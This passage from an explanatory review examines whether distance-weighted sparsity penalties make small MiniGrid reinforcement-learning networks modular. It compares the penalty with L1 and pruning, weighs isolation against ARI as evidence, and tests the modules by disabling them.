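| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.8 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 5.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 9.3 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.41 | No limit | 0.08 |

Without subtraction, the penalty is almost uniform. Soligo and colleagues settled on subtracting 0.95, which puts the ratio within the range that Liu and colleagues used.

The networks with d_s = 1 had high isolation but a low ARI, although they should have done best if geometry were what makes modules functional.

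As an extreme case, suppose training kept only vertical connections, leaving many separate chains running from bottom to top. Any way of sorting the chains into groups would give an isolation of 1, because no connection leaves a chain. The grouping that matches the neurons' activity would score no better than thousands of others, so its perfect isolation would not be evidence for that grouping.

Real networks with d_s = 1 also kept some sideways connections, but they have the same problem in a milder form. When vertical connections carry no penalty, nothing removes the useless ones, which raise isolation without organizing the network. The best results came from combining a small uniform penalty, which removes these connections, with enough distance weighting to discourage long ones. The uniform penalty is only 0.05 per unit of λ, but the method works poorly without it.

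The sweep also shows that isolation alone is weak evidence of modularity. The d_s = 1 networks would have ranked among the most modular if isolation were the only measure.

Varying d_s is an imperfect test of dose because raising it also lowers the average penalty rate. Going from 0 to 1 at the same λ reduces the average penalty 14-fold, so a sweep that changed only d_s could not separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that of its strength. The low ARI at d_s = 1 held across penalty strengths, so a weak penalty is an unlikely explanation for it. For intermediate values of d_s, a clean comparison would require networks with equal returns.

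### What the modules cost

Both versions of the work report the cost at the point where modules appear.

| | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of return | 13.7% to 20.6% | 11.4%, 12.5% and 0.8% on the three tasks |
| Parameters removed | 85% | 89% to 96.5% |
| Extra training time | 23% | 17% |

In the preprint, two modules began to appear in some of the ten random starts at a penalty strength of λ = 0.0004, where the return was 13.7% lower than without a penalty. They appeared in all ten only above λ = 0.0014, where the return was 20.6% lower on average.

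At first, the return fell as the penalty grew stronger. It then levelled off between λ = 0.0016 and 0.0026, as did Q and the total wiring cost. At 0.0028, performance began to collapse. Soligo and colleagues take this to mean that there is a limit to how sparse a network can be and still do the task. Once only essential connections remain, a somewhat stronger penalty removes nothing more until it outweighs the reward those connections bring. λ doesn't need careful tuning within the plateau, but the collapse begins soon after it.

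The preprint's modularity score, Q, rose from 0.12 without a penalty to about 0.53 at λ = 0.0014. The maximum for two modules is 0.5, so the Louvain search must have split at least some of the networks into more than the two parts visible in the drawings. Soligo and colleagues noticed this when they looked at the groups, and turned to a second method, which splits the network in two at the largest gap in one eigenvector of its connection matrix. The result matched the drawings much better, but this method finds two groups in any network, whether or not it is modular.

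### How much of the price L1 would charge

L1 probably causes most of the same loss in returns. The preprint compares the returns of L1 networks with those of distance-weighted networks over a range of penalty strengths, and Soligo and colleagues describe the two declines as closely similar. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the preprint's penalty may have been nearly uniform. It has no d_s, so if the layers were one unit apart, as the lengths in the later version imply, its rates varied by a factor of only 1.4. Such a penalty should reduce returns about as much as L1 does.

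The ablation in the conference version is more informative because its rates vary ninefold. Distance-weighted networks needed slightly more connections than uniform ones to reach similar returns, and swapping reduced that number again. Distance weighting therefore doesn't help someone who wants only a small network.

Distance weighting may let someone who wants isolated modules give up less reward. At the weaker penalties, distance-weighted networks had higher isolation than uniform networks with the same return. A uniform network would need a stronger penalty to reach the same isolation and would lose more reward. This advantage shrinks as the penalty grows, and the ablation suggests that it would mostly disappear at the strengths where every network has separate pathways.

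The reduction in parameters doesn't depend on coordinates either. In the preprint, L1 networks tolerated pruning about as well as distance-weighted ones. Soligo and colleagues could remove up to 90% of the parameters from both without lowering the return. A network trained with no penalty got worse once they removed more than 10%, and at 90% it did no better than moving at random.

Pruning can even help larger agents. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (2024) describes agents that learned to play Atari games while gradual magnitude pruning removed their weights. In a network with widened layers, removing 90% or 95% of the weights improved performance by 33%, and removing 99% left it unchanged. These networks were far larger than the MiniGrid ones and learned by a different method, so the figures don't carry over directly. But they suggest that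 the loss of return in the MiniGrid networks isn't an inevitable result of sparsity. A network with 32 neurons per layer has far fewer weights to lose. With eight inputs and four outputs, it has 1,476 weights and biases, and removing 89% to 96.5% of them would leave between about 50 and 160.

Longer training time is the only drawback clearly caused by geometry. In the preprint, most of the 23% increase came from calculating the distance-weighted penalty and little came from swapping. Nainani found the reverse for digit networks. Training took under three minutes per agent on one graphics card, so the increase hardly matters at this scale.

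### Switching off a module

A high ARI shows that connected neurons respond together, but not whether each module does a separate job. To test this, Soligo and colleagues disabled each module of one preprint network in turn, by setting all the module's weights and biases to −5, and ran 1,000 episodes.

| Network | Return | Moves it made | Moves that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.688 | All four, about equally often | 9% to 11% |
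| Horizontal module disabled | 0.151 | Only up and down | 8% |
| Vertical module disabled | 0.176 | Only left and right | 8% |

The disappearance of two moves is weak evidence, because each module includes the output neurons for its own moves, and an output with a bias of −5 will rarely win whatever the rest of the module does. The surviving module provides stronger evidence, because its moves were no more likely to end in a collision without the other module than with it.

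The returns support the same reading when compared with the best possible return. An agent that can only move up and down can reach the goal only if they start in the same column. If the starting squares are random, 3 of the 15 other squares are in that column, so the best possible return is about 0.20. The two disabled networks got 0.151 and 0.176, or roughly 75% and 88% of that maximum. Each module could evidently still steer along its own axis without the other. Some of that success would come from luck, because an agent moving at random along the goal's column would also sometimes reach the goal. A baseline of random moves would measure how much.

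This is good evidence that the modules do separate jobs in this network, and the conference version reports distinct modules for different axes in both two and three dimensions. It is weaker evidence that geometry produced the separation. The inputs are already labelled by axis, each move belongs to one axis, and steering toward a goal needs no exchange between axes, so a uniform penalty should also remove the connections between them. The preprint doesn't disable modules in an L1 network, though one would take only a few minutes to train. Its neurons could be sorted into two groups by their weights alone. If each group could still steer along its own axis with the other disabled, the distances would not be needed to separate the two jobs, at least on this task.
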